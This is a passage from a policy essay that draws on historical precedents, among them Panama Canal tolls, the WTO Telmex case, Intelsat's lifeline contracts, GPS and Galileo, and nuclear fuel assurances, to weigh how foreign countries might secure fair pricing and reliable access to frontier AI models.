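The same question returned in February 2025, when the US State Department claimed that American warships would pass through the canal free of charge. Panama now owns the canal and has a treaty duty to keep it neutral. President José Raúl Mulino denied the claim and said he could not exempt anyone from the fees, according to Fortune's *Panama's president says he didn't make a deal to let U.S. warships* (2025). In April the two governments agreed to look for a way to compensate services to warships on a "cost-neutral basis", according to the Panama Canal Authority's *Press release from the Panama Canal*. *Advancing U.S.-Panama Security Cooperation* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, called reimbursement an "elegant workaround" of the neutrality rule. Grey's distinction applies less well to this case, because the canal's owner would be compensating one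 favoured customer. An AI developer bound to charge equal prices could favour a customer in the same way, through rebates or free credits.

### Why the United States gave way in 1914

Britain asked for arbitration. According to *The Repeal of the Provision of the Panama Canal Act*, a 1914 editorial in the American Journal of International Law, a majority in Congress was willing, but not the two-thirds of the Senate needed to approve an arbitration agreement. No court or tribunal ever ruled on the exemption.

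In March 1914, Woodrow Wilson, Taft's successor, asked Congress to repeal the exemption. Wilson (1914), in *Address to a Joint Session of Congress on Panama Canal Tolls*, called it bad economic policy and a plain breach of the treaty, but he based his request on the country's reputation. He said that everyone outside the United States read the treaty as forbidding the exemption, and that the country was "too big, too powerful, too self-respecting" to strain the words of its own promises. He ended by warning that without the repeal he would not know how to handle "other matters of even greater delicacy".

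The historian Kenneth Grieb thinks one of those matters was Mexico. Wilson wanted to bring down General Victoriano Huerta, whose government Britain had recognised. Grieb writes in *Panama Canal Tolls Question* that Wilson hinted at concessions if Britain dropped its support for Huerta, and proposed the repeal after Britain had changed its policy. Grey told the House of Commons that there had been no bargain and that no correspondence had passed since Wilson took office. His denial rules out a written deal but not an unwritten understanding, and Wilson's closing words suggest that he expected the repeal to help him elsewhere.

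Repeal also did American shipowners little harm, because the canal did not open to traffic until that August and they had never received the benefit. Some senators voted for repeal even though they thought the exemption lawful, because they disliked it as economic policy. The Senate still took three months and added a clause reserving any right the United States might have to favour its own ships.

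Britain was the world's leading shipping nation and had influence over something Wilson wanted. Jamaica or Kenya would have much less to offer in a dispute over AI prices, and would depend more on the home state's concern for its reputation.

### The Telmex case

The Panama treaty required "just and equitable" charges, but the dispute was about whether they were equal. The World Trade Organization (WTO) tested a rule about price levels in its first case solely about services, which concerned telephone calls from the United States to Mexico.

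An American phone company could carry a call to the border but had to pay a Mexican company to complete it. Mexico had opened long-distance service to competition in 1997, and 27 carriers took part. Under its rules, however, the carrier with the most outgoing calls negotiated the charge for incoming calls on behalf of them all. That carrier was always Telmex, the former monopoly. Every other carrier had to charge the rate Telmex negotiated, and all the carriers shared the incoming calls in proportion to the calls each sent abroad. A carrier therefore could not win more American business by cutting its price.

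Mexico had adopted the telecommunications Reference Paper, a set of competition rules that WTO members could add to their commitments on services. The paper defines a "major supplier" as one that can materially affect price and supply in its market because it controls essential facilities or because of its market position. Such a supplier must connect other companies to its network on non-discriminatory terms, with quality no worse than it provides for its own services. It must also charge "cost-oriented rates" that are transparent and reasonable. Governments must prevent major suppliers from engaging in anti-competitive practices.

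The United States asked for consultations in August 2000 and later took the case to a panel. It estimated that American companies were paying, on average, 2.5 times what it cost to complete their calls (López Linaldi 2009, *The Mexico — Telecoms Case*). Mexico disputed that the rule applied to these charges and did not submit its own cost figures, even when the panel invited it to.

In April 2004 the panel ruled that the charges were not cost-oriented, which it read as meaning based on the cost of supplying the service. One accepted way to calculate that cost is long-run average incremental cost, the extra cost per unit of providing the service over a period long enough for the company to adjust its equipment. The panel did not require this method. It compared the international charge with evidence such as what Telmex charged for connecting calls inside Mexico, and the gap was too wide for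 any reasonable method to explain. It also held that the uniform rate, which kept the price high, had the effect of a price-fixing cartel, and that Mexico could not excuse the arrangement on the grounds that its own law required it.

Neither country appealed. Under the settlement, which the ITU's *World Trade Organization Dispute Settlement Body Adopts Panel Report on Mexican Measures* reproduces, Mexico had two months to abolish the uniform rate, the sharing of calls and Telmex's sole right to negotiate, and thirteen months to allow companies to resell long-distance service. The two governments relied on competition to produce a new rate, but the United States could reopen the matter if rates rose above those agreed in May 2004. In return, the United States accepted that Mexico would keep its ban on bringing calls in over leased lines. Using those lines would have let American carriers avoid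 the charge.

Mexico told the WTO in August 2005 that it had complied, five years after the first complaint. American carriers had estimated their overpayments since 2000 at well over $1 billion, according to the US Trade Representative's *U.S. Wins Telecommunications Case against Mexico in WTO* (2004). The settlement refunded none of that money. Lower charges also did not guarantee cheaper calls. Sidak and Singer found in *Uberregulation without Economics* (2004) that American callers would have saved more if the three big US carriers had competed harder.

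Mexico may not have minded losing the case. Neven and Mavroidis suggest that its government had already tried to curb Telmex, and that the ruling let it do so while blaming the WTO. A rule on AI prices might likewise work best when part of the home state's government already wants to restrain the supplier.

Neven and Mavroidis also think the panel was wrong to apply the Reference Paper. They argue that Mexico was selling a service to American phone companies, so the case was about exports, on which Mexico had made no commitments. They found no WTO member that had made export commitments in telecommunications. Their objection matters for AI because Anthropic's sales to a hospital in Lyon are exports too. The WTO's services agreement mainly protects foreign companies that want to sell in a country's market. A user state that wants to protect its people as buyers would need the home state to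 accept an explicit duty about what its companies charge abroad.

### When two prices serve more people than one

Sidak and Singer objected that the panel's measure, incremental cost, left out much of Telmex's expense. Telmex had to serve the whole country, including remote areas, and maintain a network large enough for busy periods even when few calls came through. Mexico had no separate fund for rural service and had chosen to recover part of the cost from international calls, most of which began in the United States, the richer country. The ruling therefore threatened a subsidy from American callers to rural Mexico. The subsidy was badly targeted, because carriers with no rural duties collected the same high rate as Telmex.

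Suppliers with large fixed costs often charge customers different prices for reasons unrelated to the cost of serving them, which economists call price discrimination. An AI developer spends heavily on training a model before it sells any replies, and each reply costs comparatively little to produce.

Suppose a developer spends $800 million a year on training and $10 a year on computing for each user. A rich country has 10 million potential users, each willing to pay up to $100 a year. A poor country has 20 million, each willing to pay up to $20.

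With a single price of $100, only people in the rich country buy. The developer earns $90 on each of 10 million users, or $900 million, which leaves a profit of $100 million after training costs. With a single price of $20, all 30 million people buy, but the developer earns only $10 on each and loses $500 million. It will therefore charge $100, and people in the poor country will not get access.

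If the developer charges $100 in the rich country and $20 in the poor one, it serves everyone and its profit rises to $300 million. It could also cut the rich country's price to $80 and still make the original $100 million. The rich country's users would be better off because the poor country's users, at $20 each, would contribute $200 million towards training.

Cost-based pricing would not achieve this. Spreading all the costs over 30 million users gives a price of about $37, which nobody in the poor country would pay. Without those users, the price for the rest would have to rise to $90. If the rule counted only the computing cost, as Sidak and Singer feared for Telmex, everyone could buy at $10, but the developer would lose all $800 million and have no reason to train another model.

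National treatment allows the two prices if the rich country is the developer's home state, because foreigners then pay less than the developer's own nationals. Under most-favoured-nation treatment, if both countries are foreign members of the treaty, the rich one can demand the $20 price, and the developer's best response is to stop offering that price. A treaty with a most-favoured-nation rule would therefore need an exception for discounts to poorer countries, like the postal union's lower tier.

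Such an exception has two weaknesses. Customers in the rich country may buy through a reseller in the poor one, so the developer will offer the discount only if it can prevent that. Suppliers also set their mark-ups by how easily customers can leave, which depends only partly on poverty. A start-up in California can choose among several developers, but a poor country's ministry may have to pay whatever its supplier asks if it has built its tax system around one model. National treatment would help such a ministry, because it caps the charge at the home price but lets the developer charge less.

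### How developers price AI

Developers charge software customers by the token, a fragment of text that is often shorter than a word. Anthropic's list price for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens in its replies. The dollar price was the same in Nairobi and Boston, which satisfies the first rule. But models split text in many languages into more tokens than the same text in English, so a document can cost more to process in Amharic.

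Most of the published price differences have some basis in cost. OpenAI and Anthropic halve the price of requests that can wait up to a day, because they can run them when machines would otherwise be idle. OpenAI also charges more for faster processing. Amazon's and Google's clouds charged 10 per cent more for Claude Sonnet 4.5 when a customer required processing in a particular region. An American bank that wanted its data to stay in the United States paid the same surcharge as a German bank that wanted its data to stay in Frankfurt. Foreign customers may still pay it more often, if their laws require local processing.

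OpenAI and Anthropic also publish their rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use in a given period. They raise a customer's limits as the customer spends more. The same schedule applies everywhere, but a small firm in a poor country will take longer to reach the higher limits.

Some prices depend openly on who or where the customer is. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, or less than $5, and in the United States in January 2026 for $8. As in the two-price example, a strict same-price rule would have prohibited this. Also in August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their assistants to US federal agencies for $1. A French ministry paying the ordinary price could complain that this breached national treatment. Taft's argument about coastwise ships would be a fair reply, since a French ministry does not compete with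 an American one. A treaty could allow special rates for governments, as American law does for telegrams, as long as it listed the exception.

Large customers get discounts, reserved capacity and priority in the queue through private contracts, so a published price is only the most that anyone pays. An inspector would need to see those contracts in confidence to enforce most-favoured-nation or national treatment.

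The Telmex panel faced a similar lack of information and used indirect evidence. For AI, such evidence could come from open-weight models, because several companies may sell access to the same one, and competition pushes their prices towards the cost of computing. An inspector could compare those prices with what a developer charges for a closed model of similar size, if the developer disclosed the size. The gap would include training costs as well as profit, so the treaty would need a rule on how much of the training costs each country's customers should bear.

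## Shared ownership in place of a promise in satellite services

Telegrams, letters and international phone calls all depended on promises by a foreign supplier or its government. A user state can instead buy part of the supplier, which lets it help set prices and gives it a share of the profit. From 1964 to 2001, a growing group of countries jointly owned a worldwide satellite network called Intelsat (International Telecommunications Satellite Organization).

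### Ownership in proportion to use

In December 1961 the UN General Assembly resolved that all nations should have satellite communication as soon as practicable "on a global and non-discriminatory basis". *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) describes how in 1962 the US Congress created Comsat, a company owned by private shareholders, and told it to find foreign partners for a worldwide system. The same law called for attention to the needs of poorer countries.

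The technology suited a shared system. A geostationary satellite circles the Earth once a day, so it stays above the same point on the equator and can reach up to a third of the planet's surface. Building and launching one is expensive, but serving each additional ground station costs the operator almost nothing.

Under the interim agreements of August 1964, Comsat began with 61 per cent of the investment and managed the system. Votes were proportional to investment, and the agreements kept Comsat's share above half however many countries joined, so its partners could not outvote it on important decisions. In 1965 the partnership, which by then included 44 nations, launched Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite.

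Eighty-five countries then made a permanent treaty, the 1971 *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)*, which cites the UN resolution in its preamble. It took effect in February 1973 and reduced Comsat's control. Each government had one vote in an Assembly. Each also appointed a telecommunications body, usually its state post and telephone service, to provide the money and use the satellites. The United States appointed Comsat. On the Board of Governors, which bought the satellites and set the charges, votes depended on each member's share of the traffic, and no governor could cast more than 40 per cent of them. By 1999 the American share of traffic, investment and votes had fallen to about 22 per cent.

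Tying ownership to use made pricing much less contentious. Suppose the network costs $200 million a year to run and collects $300 million in charges. A country with 2 per cent of the traffic pays $6 million and, as a 2 per cent owner, gets back $2 million of the profit, for a net cost of $4 million. If the board raises total charges to $400 million, the country pays $8 million and gets back $4 million, so its net cost is still $4 million. Members therefore could not exploit one another by raising the general price level, although the profit went to the phone service that held the share, not to the people making calls.

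The treaty also required the same charge for the same type of use everywhere. A circuit to a small island cost as much as one across the North Atlantic, so users of busy routes subsidised "thin" routes, which carried little traffic. The subsidy was probably modest. Katkin reports that in 1997–98 the 63 thin routes from the United States that no other carrier served brought in $19 million, out of $263 million for all American international routes on Intelsat. Competitors even claimed to want these routes for their monopoly profits, though the US Government Accountability Office thought some carried too little traffic to attract anyone.

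### What the co-owners could protect

Intelsat owned the satellites, and as a treaty organisation it was immune from its members' lawsuits, taxes and trade policies. A letter like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would probably have had no legal force against Intelsat. By 2000 it served 214 countries and territories, and its members included several countries under American sanctions.

The co-owners could outvote their largest partner, the United States, but they had less protection against competition from it. Under Article XIV of the treaty, members were not to set up or use a separate international system that would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". In November 1984 President Ronald Reagan declared that the national interest required separate systems. Two months later Intelsat adopted a resolution urging members not to take part in any such system between the United States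 and Europe. Of its 109 members, only the United States opposed the resolution. The FCC authorised the new systems anyway, Intelsat never used its veto, and the American company PanAmSat launched a rival satellite in 1988.

### The sale of the network

Transoceanic fibre-optic cables, which also arrived in 1988, took much of the telephone traffic. By 1999 Intelsat owned only 17 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit. Rivals complained about its immunities, and its own managers wanted to be free of the duties that came with those immunities. Its director general told Congress in 1998 that Intelsat had to reach every point on the globe, charge everyone alike and negotiate decisions among 143 members. In 2000 Congress passed a law requiring privatisation, and that November the members unanimously agreed on the terms.

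On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a new company with a parent in Bermuda and an American subsidiary that held FCC licences. The former co-owners became ordinary shareholders. In January 2005 private investors bought the company for $5 billion, including $2 billion of debt. American law barred the old owners from regaining control.

Poorer members feared that a private owner would drop them or raise their prices, so the members kept a small treaty organisation, now known as ITSO, which has no satellites. It supervises the company's compliance with three duties: to maintain global coverage and connections, to serve "lifeline" customers who depend on the network, and to give access without discrimination. The company accepted these duties in a contract with ITSO, the Public Services Agreement.

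### The lifeline contracts

The company also signed contracts with individual customers under what it called the Lifeline Connectivity Obligation. These contracts guaranteed that existing service would continue or expand, at prices no higher than before privatisation, until at least 2013. Customers only had to commit to buying capacity for a year at a time.

Sixty-nine countries qualified because their annual income was below $755 a head or they had fewer than three telephone lines per hundred people. A further 27 countries and territories qualified for all their international traffic because they had no affordable alternative, and 14 more qualified for particular links. A country that lost its other connections in a war or an earthquake could claim the same terms, normally for up to six months. Bolivia's income of $950 a head was above the limit for the income test, although it was less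 than a fifth of the world average.

The price cap protected customers against increases but, unlike the old uniform charges, did not entitle them to a share of falling costs. ITSO later negotiated a price index that, according to its director general in 2004, would give lifeline customers market prices "under certain conditions". The company had to cover any losses on these contracts itself, because its competitors had no similar duty and did not contribute to the cost.

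### How the guarantee fared

Katkin concluded in 2005 that the lifeline commitments were secure. He argued that they would survive a bankruptcy, because a buyer of the satellites would have to honor the contracts, and that existing US law left the president little power to cut off a country's service.

According to the FCC (2025), the last of the contracts expired in 2019. Intelsat filed for bankruptcy in May 2020 with nearly $15 billion of debt, too late to test the first argument. In October 2025, ITSO's *DG Contribution on Updates to the Recommendations from the Working Group* (2025) still called for "appropriate measures" to ensure that the company kept serving lifeline customers.

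ITSO had also lost much of its power to supervise the company. Intelsat had agreed to fund it after 2013, but only in amounts the two sides would negotiate. ITSO's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) says that Intelsat refused to pay from 2019 and stopped providing all the information it had agreed to report. ITSO began arbitration, which the bankruptcy suspended. ITSO could not determine whether Intelsat had met its duties in 2025. Its working paper also raises the concern that a US bankruptcy court might treat the Public Services Agreement as an "executory" contract, one that both sides still have to perform and that a bankrupt company may reject.

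In July 2025 the Luxembourg company SES bought Intelsat. *Wiley Advises Intelsat in $3.1 Billion Satellite Merger with SES* (2025), an announcement by Intelsat's law firm, gives the price as $3.1 billion. The FCC's licence conditions require any successor to sign the Public Services Agreement, so SES inherited the general duties. It also agreed to fund ITSO until the end of fiscal 2028, but the price-capped contracts did not return.

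ITSO's members still have one asset to bargain with, the orbital positions and frequencies they reserved for Intelsat when they owned it. A treaty amendment in force since 2017 allows other operators to use these if Intelsat goes bankrupt or leaves them idle, provided the new operator accepts the same duties. But the United States and Britain, which hold the registrations, decide whom to license.

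Katkin's second argument held up less well. Katkin himself noted that in 2001 the US State Department refused an export licence for a satellite that Intelsat planned to launch on a Chinese rocket, and the company cancelled the satellite. In 2012 Intelsat was carrying Iranian state channels under a US Treasury licence, and a company spokesman said it was obliged to serve Iran because it had been a treaty organisation (Advanced Television, 2012). The next year the US government told Intelsat not to extend the state broadcaster's contracts, and the company said it would stop the service on 1 July (Forrester, 2013, *Intelsat suspends Iranian TV channels*). It restored 24 channels in February 2014, after the US eased sanctions (Forrester, 2014, *Intelsat reinstates 24 Iranian channels*).

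Iran belongs to ITSO, and under the Public Services Agreement the company fails in its duty if it denies a country full access "on any ground other than a commercial basis". The removal is hard to reconcile with that clause. The episode shows how the American government could switch a member's service off and on once the network belonged to a company under its jurisdiction. European ownership might not have helped Iran, though, since SES and the Paris-based operator Eutelsat had dropped Iranian channels too.

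### Symphonie and the rocket that Europe did not have

Intelsat's members owned satellites but not the rockets that launched them. France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to build Symphonie, a pair of experimental communications satellites. They planned to launch them on Europa, a rocket that several European countries were developing together, but it kept failing and its sponsors abandoned it in 1973. The two governments had to turn to the United States for a launch.

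The United States agreed to launch the Symphonie satellites only for experimental use, so France and Germany could not use them for a commercial service that would compete with Intelsat. American rockets put them into orbit in December 1974 and August 1975.

Washington's argument had some merit, since France and Germany were members of Intelsat and Article XIV restricted separate systems partly to stop them from taking the busy routes whose revenue supported the less-used ones. But the United States was the largest shareholder, and American firms built most of the satellites, so protecting the shared network also protected an American lead. A decade later, the United States set the same concern aside when PanAmSat and other American companies wanted to compete, which weakens the argument further.

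In July 1973, when the American terms were already known, European ministers approved a French proposal for a new rocket, later named Ariane. France agreed to pay more than 60 per cent of the cost. Symphonie was one reason, but France had also long wanted its own launcher, and Europa's failure had left European engineers without a project. The French could cite the launch terms as a concrete example of dependence, which helped them persuade partners who thought it cheaper to buy American rockets. Ariane first flew in December 1979. Intelsat itself bought a launch on it in 1983, and by the late 1980s it was carrying about half of the world's commercial satellites.

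### GPS, the free service that Europe duplicated

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a set of American military satellites that broadcast time signals, which receivers use to calculate their position. Foreign users own no part of it and pay nothing. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, the Reagan administration announced that civilians everywhere could use GPS once it was ready.

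Civilians got a worse GPS signal than the US military. From 1990 the Defense Department deliberately added errors to the public signal, a practice called selective availability, so that an enemy could not use it to aim weapons. A civilian receiver could be wrong by up to about 100 metres. The US Coast Guard meanwhile broadcast corrections that removed most of the error near American ports, partly undoing the Defense Department's work.

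In 1994 the United States told the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for air travel, that it would keep the civilian signal free for the foreseeable future and give at least six years' notice before ending it. A 1996 presidential policy promised to end the deliberate errors within ten years. President Bill Clinton ended them early, in May 2000, and accuracy improved overnight to about 20 metres or better. In 2007 the government announced that its next generation of satellites would not be able to add such errors.

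The United States has kept these promises, and six years' notice is far longer than the one year that postal union members must give. But the promises were statements of American policy. They came with no compensation for a failure, and no outside body could enforce them. When Clinton ended the deliberate errors in the signal, his government said it could still deny the signal to a particular region if national security required it.

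European governments decided that this was not enough. The European Commission proposed a civilian system, Galileo, in 1999, while the deliberate errors were still in place, and transport ministers approved it in March 2002, after the errors had ended. The US deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, had written to European defence ministers in December 2001 to object, partly because Galileo's planned signals could interfere with a new military GPS signal. The two sides settled the dispute over signals in 2004.

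Supporters of Galileo argued that aircraft, banks and power grids should not depend on a foreign military system that offered no guarantee of service. They also wanted the business for European industry, so fear of a cutoff explains only part of the decision. The project was expensive and late. Private investors pulled out in 2007, the EU took over the cost, and Galileo began its first services only in December 2016. In July 2019 a fault took most of it down for about a week, but many users hardly noticed because their receivers also used GPS, and having two independent systems protected them better than a promise from either government.

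### When a share in the supplier was enough

Intelsat's smaller members kept their access as long as the organisation owned the satellites, outside any one country's jurisdiction. The United States also needed them, because an American could not call Lagos by satellite without a Nigerian ground station and Nigeria's permission to use it. That mutual need weakened as cables and rival satellites provided other routes. The members then exchanged their shares for money and a contract whose most valuable terms lasted eighteen years.

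Owning a share of Intelsat protected countries' access only to what they jointly owned. Symphonie's builders were Intelsat shareholders and still needed an American rocket. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) suggests pooled regional capability as one response to the June 2026 cutoff, but such a pool would still depend on the United States if it bought all its chips there.

Only some countries could afford to build their own alternatives, and Kiribati could not have built Ariane or Galileo. It can use Galileo's open signal for free because one more receiver costs the operator nothing. An AI model, however, uses computing power for every reply, so a second supplier would have less reason to serve poor countries for free.

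Britain's experience with Galileo shows how a co-owner can lose its rights. Britain had contributed about £1.2 billion through the EU budget, and British firms had helped build the satellites. When it left the EU, it lost access to Galileo's encrypted government signal, which EU rules restrict to members unless the bloc makes a special agreement. The British government considered building its own system, at an estimated cost of several billion pounds, but dropped the plan in 2020. Britain can still use the open signal, which is also available to countries that contributed nothing.

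## Assured supply of a dangerous technology in nuclear fuel

Suppliers of nuclear fuel worried that foreign customers would use it to make bombs, a concern that rarely arose for governments providing telegraph, postal and satellite services. The fuel suppliers therefore asked their customers to accept inspections in return. Frontier AI raises a similar concern, since the stated reason for the US order of June 2026 was that foreign military intelligence services might use Anthropic's models.

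Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the part that reactors need as fuel, and enrichment raises that share. In the 1970s most power reactors used uranium enriched to 2 or 3 per cent, while nuclear weapons required more than 90 per cent, according to a 1975 report by GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress. The same process produces both, so a country that can make its own reactor fuel already has some of what it needs to make a weapon.

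### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty promised

The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Countries that had not exploded a nuclear device before 1967 promised never to acquire one. They also agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material through a system of accounts and inspections known as safeguards. In return, the five recognised nuclear powers promised to work towards disarmament, and all parties promised to cooperate on nuclear energy.

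Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes "without discrimination", and commits the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. According to the IAEA expert group report *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), the drafters worded the article so that the treaty could not later be read as restricting peaceful technology.

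But Article IV names no supplier, quantity, price or date. A country that could not buy fuel could complain that the suppliers had not done enough, but it could not claim that anyone owed it a particular shipment. Many countries without nuclear weapons have complained that export restrictions went back on the original bargain. Some see it as a distortion of Article IV that the suppliers are mostly the nuclear powers and a few close allies, according to *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2017).

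In the early 1970s, countries that needed enriched uranium had hardly any choice of supplier. GAO reported that the United States was the only country selling enrichment abroad on a large scale. Customers usually sent their own natural uranium to one of three US government plants, built for the weapons programme, and paid for the enrichment. French and British plants could do little more than meet demand at home. The Soviet Union was starting to offer slightly lower prices. A new American plant would cost about $3 billion and take about eight years to build, far more than a country with one or two reactors could justify.

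### The closed order book of 1974

In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American plants, told customers to sign contracts eight years before their first delivery. Those who needed first deliveries between mid-1978 and mid-1982 had until 30 June 1974. At the end of May 1974 the AEC's Brussels office expected Western European requests for only seven reactors. By the deadline it had received requests for 33, partly because the oil crisis had sped up nuclear programmes.

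The AEC thought it could stretch its plants to fuel reactors with a total capacity of 320,000 megawatts, but signed contracts and pending requests came to 364,000 megawatts. On 9 June it stopped signing new contracts.

The United States had promised its foreign partners "equitable access" to enrichment, and officials had said this meant first come, first served. Applied strictly, that rule would have given Japan 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted and Western Europe one of its 33. Officials therefore moved six contracts from Japan to France, West Germany, Spain and Puerto Rico. They also gave priority to Mexico and Yugoslavia because of earlier commitments through the IAEA. During the freeze they signed provisional contracts with Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Richard Nixon had promised them.

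In August all 15 American applicants got firm contracts, but only 33 of the 78 foreign requests did. The AEC answered the other 45 requests with contracts that would take effect only if regulators approved plutonium as a reactor fuel. Nixon assured these customers that the United States would supply them anyway. The AEC then stopped taking orders and left further expansion to private industry, although no company had committed to building a plant.

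A shortage of capacity caused the gap in contracting, and no customer lost fuel that it was already receiving. Even so, the State Department's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group* (1974) warned that the gap was causing "substantial international strains" and pushing customers to buy elsewhere or build their own plants. *Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (1986), a law article, concludes that American policy hastened the loss of the country's monopoly. The United States began taking new orders again after about five years. In 1979 an official at the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, described discouraging progress in winning back a reputation for reliability, though some German and Spanish contracts had ended because the reactor projects had stalled or failed.

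The interagency study also explained that Washington valued other countries' dependence on American fuel because a country that needed regular refuelling had a strong reason to keep its safeguards promises. This made assured supply an awkward goal for the United States, since a customer with a guaranteed substitute is harder to pressure.

An AI developer that runs short of computing power would face the AEC's problem. A treaty that promised only "equitable access" would let the developer's home state decide what was equitable after the shortage had begun.

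### Tarapur and the law of 1978

In 1963 the United States and India agreed that American firms would help build a nuclear power station at Tarapur, near Bombay, and that the United States would supply the plant's fuel for thirty years, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site. India never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in May 1974 it carried out what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

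The US Congress responded with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978, which barred nuclear exports to countries outside the five recognised nuclear powers unless they accepted safeguards on all their nuclear activities. India refused, and although Tarapur was under safeguards, other Indian facilities were not.

The two governments disagreed about whether a law passed in 1978 could change an agreement made in 1963. P. V. Narasimha Rao, the Indian foreign minister, told parliament that it could not, so the fuel was due until 1993. The Americans replied that Congress would not accept this. President Jimmy Carter lobbied Congress for a shipment, and in late 1980 the United States released two, but only one arrived, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant* (1982), the record of a debate in India's upper house.

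In July 1982 the United States proposed that France supply the fuel instead, on the terms of the 1963 agreement. India accepted after checking with France. France then added the condition that some safeguards continue after 1993, which India had already refused when the United States asked for it. In the debate that October, opposition members doubted that France would be any more reliable, and Piloo Mody urged the government to arrange a domestic supply. French fuel arrived in May 1983.

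The arrangement worked partly because the United States, which could not deliver the fuel under its own law, wanted a way out and did not object to someone else supplying it. Unlike Fable 5's users, the power station also had a stock to draw on, so its reactors could keep running while the three governments negotiated. According to a member's question in the debate, the prime minister had said that the existing fuel would last until 1984.

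French supply did not settle the dispute over safeguards. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of nuclear weapons, later accused India of breaching the agreement. It argued that the United States could suspend the French deliveries because France was acting on the United States' behalf. On that view, the home state keeps control over a substitute supplier it has chosen.

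The United States changed its policy after India had waited thirty years, although India had still not accepted safeguards on all its facilities. In September 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of exporting countries, exempted India from its ban at the Bush administration's request. A new US-India agreement took effect that December, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (2011) records.

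### Iran's share in Eurodif

Iran tried to secure its fuel by buying into a supplier, as Intelsat's members had done with satellites. Eurodif, founded in 1973, was an enrichment company in France with Belgian, Iranian, Italian and Spanish partners. In 1974 the Shah lent the French atomic energy commission $1 billion to build the plant, and the loan entitled Iran to buy a tenth of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

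After the 1979 revolution, Iran's new leaders had little interest in nuclear power. They cancelled the agreement, stopped paying and asked for their money back. France claimed compensation for the cancelled orders. The two sides settled at the end of 1991, and Iran got $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. By then Iran wanted the uranium after all, but France refused to deliver it, saying the contract had expired in 1990.

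Iran kept an indirect 10 per cent stake in Eurodif, because its atomic energy organisation owned 40 per cent of a holding company that owned 25 per cent of Eurodif. But the settlement gave Iran no access to the technology and no right to take any uranium, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Statement by French Ministry of Foreign Affairs Spokesperson on Iran's Position* (2007). France had also stopped paying Iran's dividends, because the UN Security Council had ordered states to freeze the atomic energy organisation's funds.

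Iran has cited this history ever since as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable. During talks in Vienna in 2009 on fuel for Iran, it asked the other countries to exclude France, The Hindu reported. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, wrote in 2025 that the Europeans had "reneged on the agreement" after the revolution. That account omits Iran's own cancellation in 1979. France's refusal in 1991 is therefore better evidence for Iran's complaint than anything France did just after the Shah fell.

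Eurodif's structure gave Iran little protection because French law alone governed it. Urenco, its European rival, operated under a treaty between Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. Intelsat was also not subject to any single member's laws while it owned its satellites. A country that bought shares in an American AI developer would be closer to Iran's position.

### Why the Committee on Assurances of Supply failed

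Governments tried to rebuild trust together. An international study of the nuclear fuel cycle, which ran from 1977 to 1980, suggested two emergency measures. Suppliers could form a "safety net" by promising to replace one another's missing deliveries, or an international bank could hold a stock of fuel. In 1980 the IAEA set up the Committee on Assurances of Supply to work out the details.

The committee tried to make decisions by consensus, according to the United Nations, so any member state could hold up its work. Its main task was to agree on principles for nuclear cooperation, and separate talks covered emergency supply. By 1987 it had agreed on neither and had suspended its work indefinitely.

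The IAEA's expert group blamed this failure, and those of similar projects, chiefly on disagreement about which non-proliferation commitments a country must accept to qualify for help. Suppliers wanted stricter commitments, while many developing countries thought that signing the treaty already entitled them to access. At the IAEA's 1987 general conference, Iran's delegate complained that the more such countries met their treaty obligations, the less they benefited from nuclear energy, according to the *Provisional Record of the Two Hundred and Ninety-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1988).

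Many countries without nuclear power stations also refused to settle for a partial agreement. They had no immediate use for an emergency stock, so they lost little by holding out for general principles. Countries with reactors might have accepted the stock alone. The issue had also become less urgent, because the West was building fewer reactors and the feared enrichment shortage never came.

An AI treaty could run into the same difficulty if it tied emergency access to wider demands, such as technology transfer. A smaller agreement among countries that already depended on foreign models would have a better chance of succeeding.

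### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, revived the idea in 2003. In December 2010 the IAEA's 35-member Board of Governors approved a bank of low-enriched uranium, the kind used in power stations. Kazakhstan offered a site the following year. The bank opened in 2017 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in the east of the country and received its second and last shipment in December 2019.

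The IAEA owns the uranium and Kazakhstan operates the store. The store can hold 90 tonnes, enough to fuel one large reactor, according to Arms Control Today. The world has more than 400 power reactors. Donors gave $150 million to cover the uranium and about twenty years of running costs, The Times of Central Asia reported. The donors included the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway, Kazakhstan and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

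A country that wants the uranium must show that exceptional circumstances have disrupted the fuel supply to a nuclear power station. It must also have failed to find fuel on the market, from another government or by any other means. The IAEA's published criteria do not require the disruption to have a political cause, but an ordinary high price would not be enough.

The country must then pass three safeguards tests. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers all its nuclear material. The IAEA must have concluded in its latest report that the country has not diverted any declared material. The Board must not be considering any issue about the country's safeguards. The director general decides whether the request meets the criteria and keeps the Board informed.

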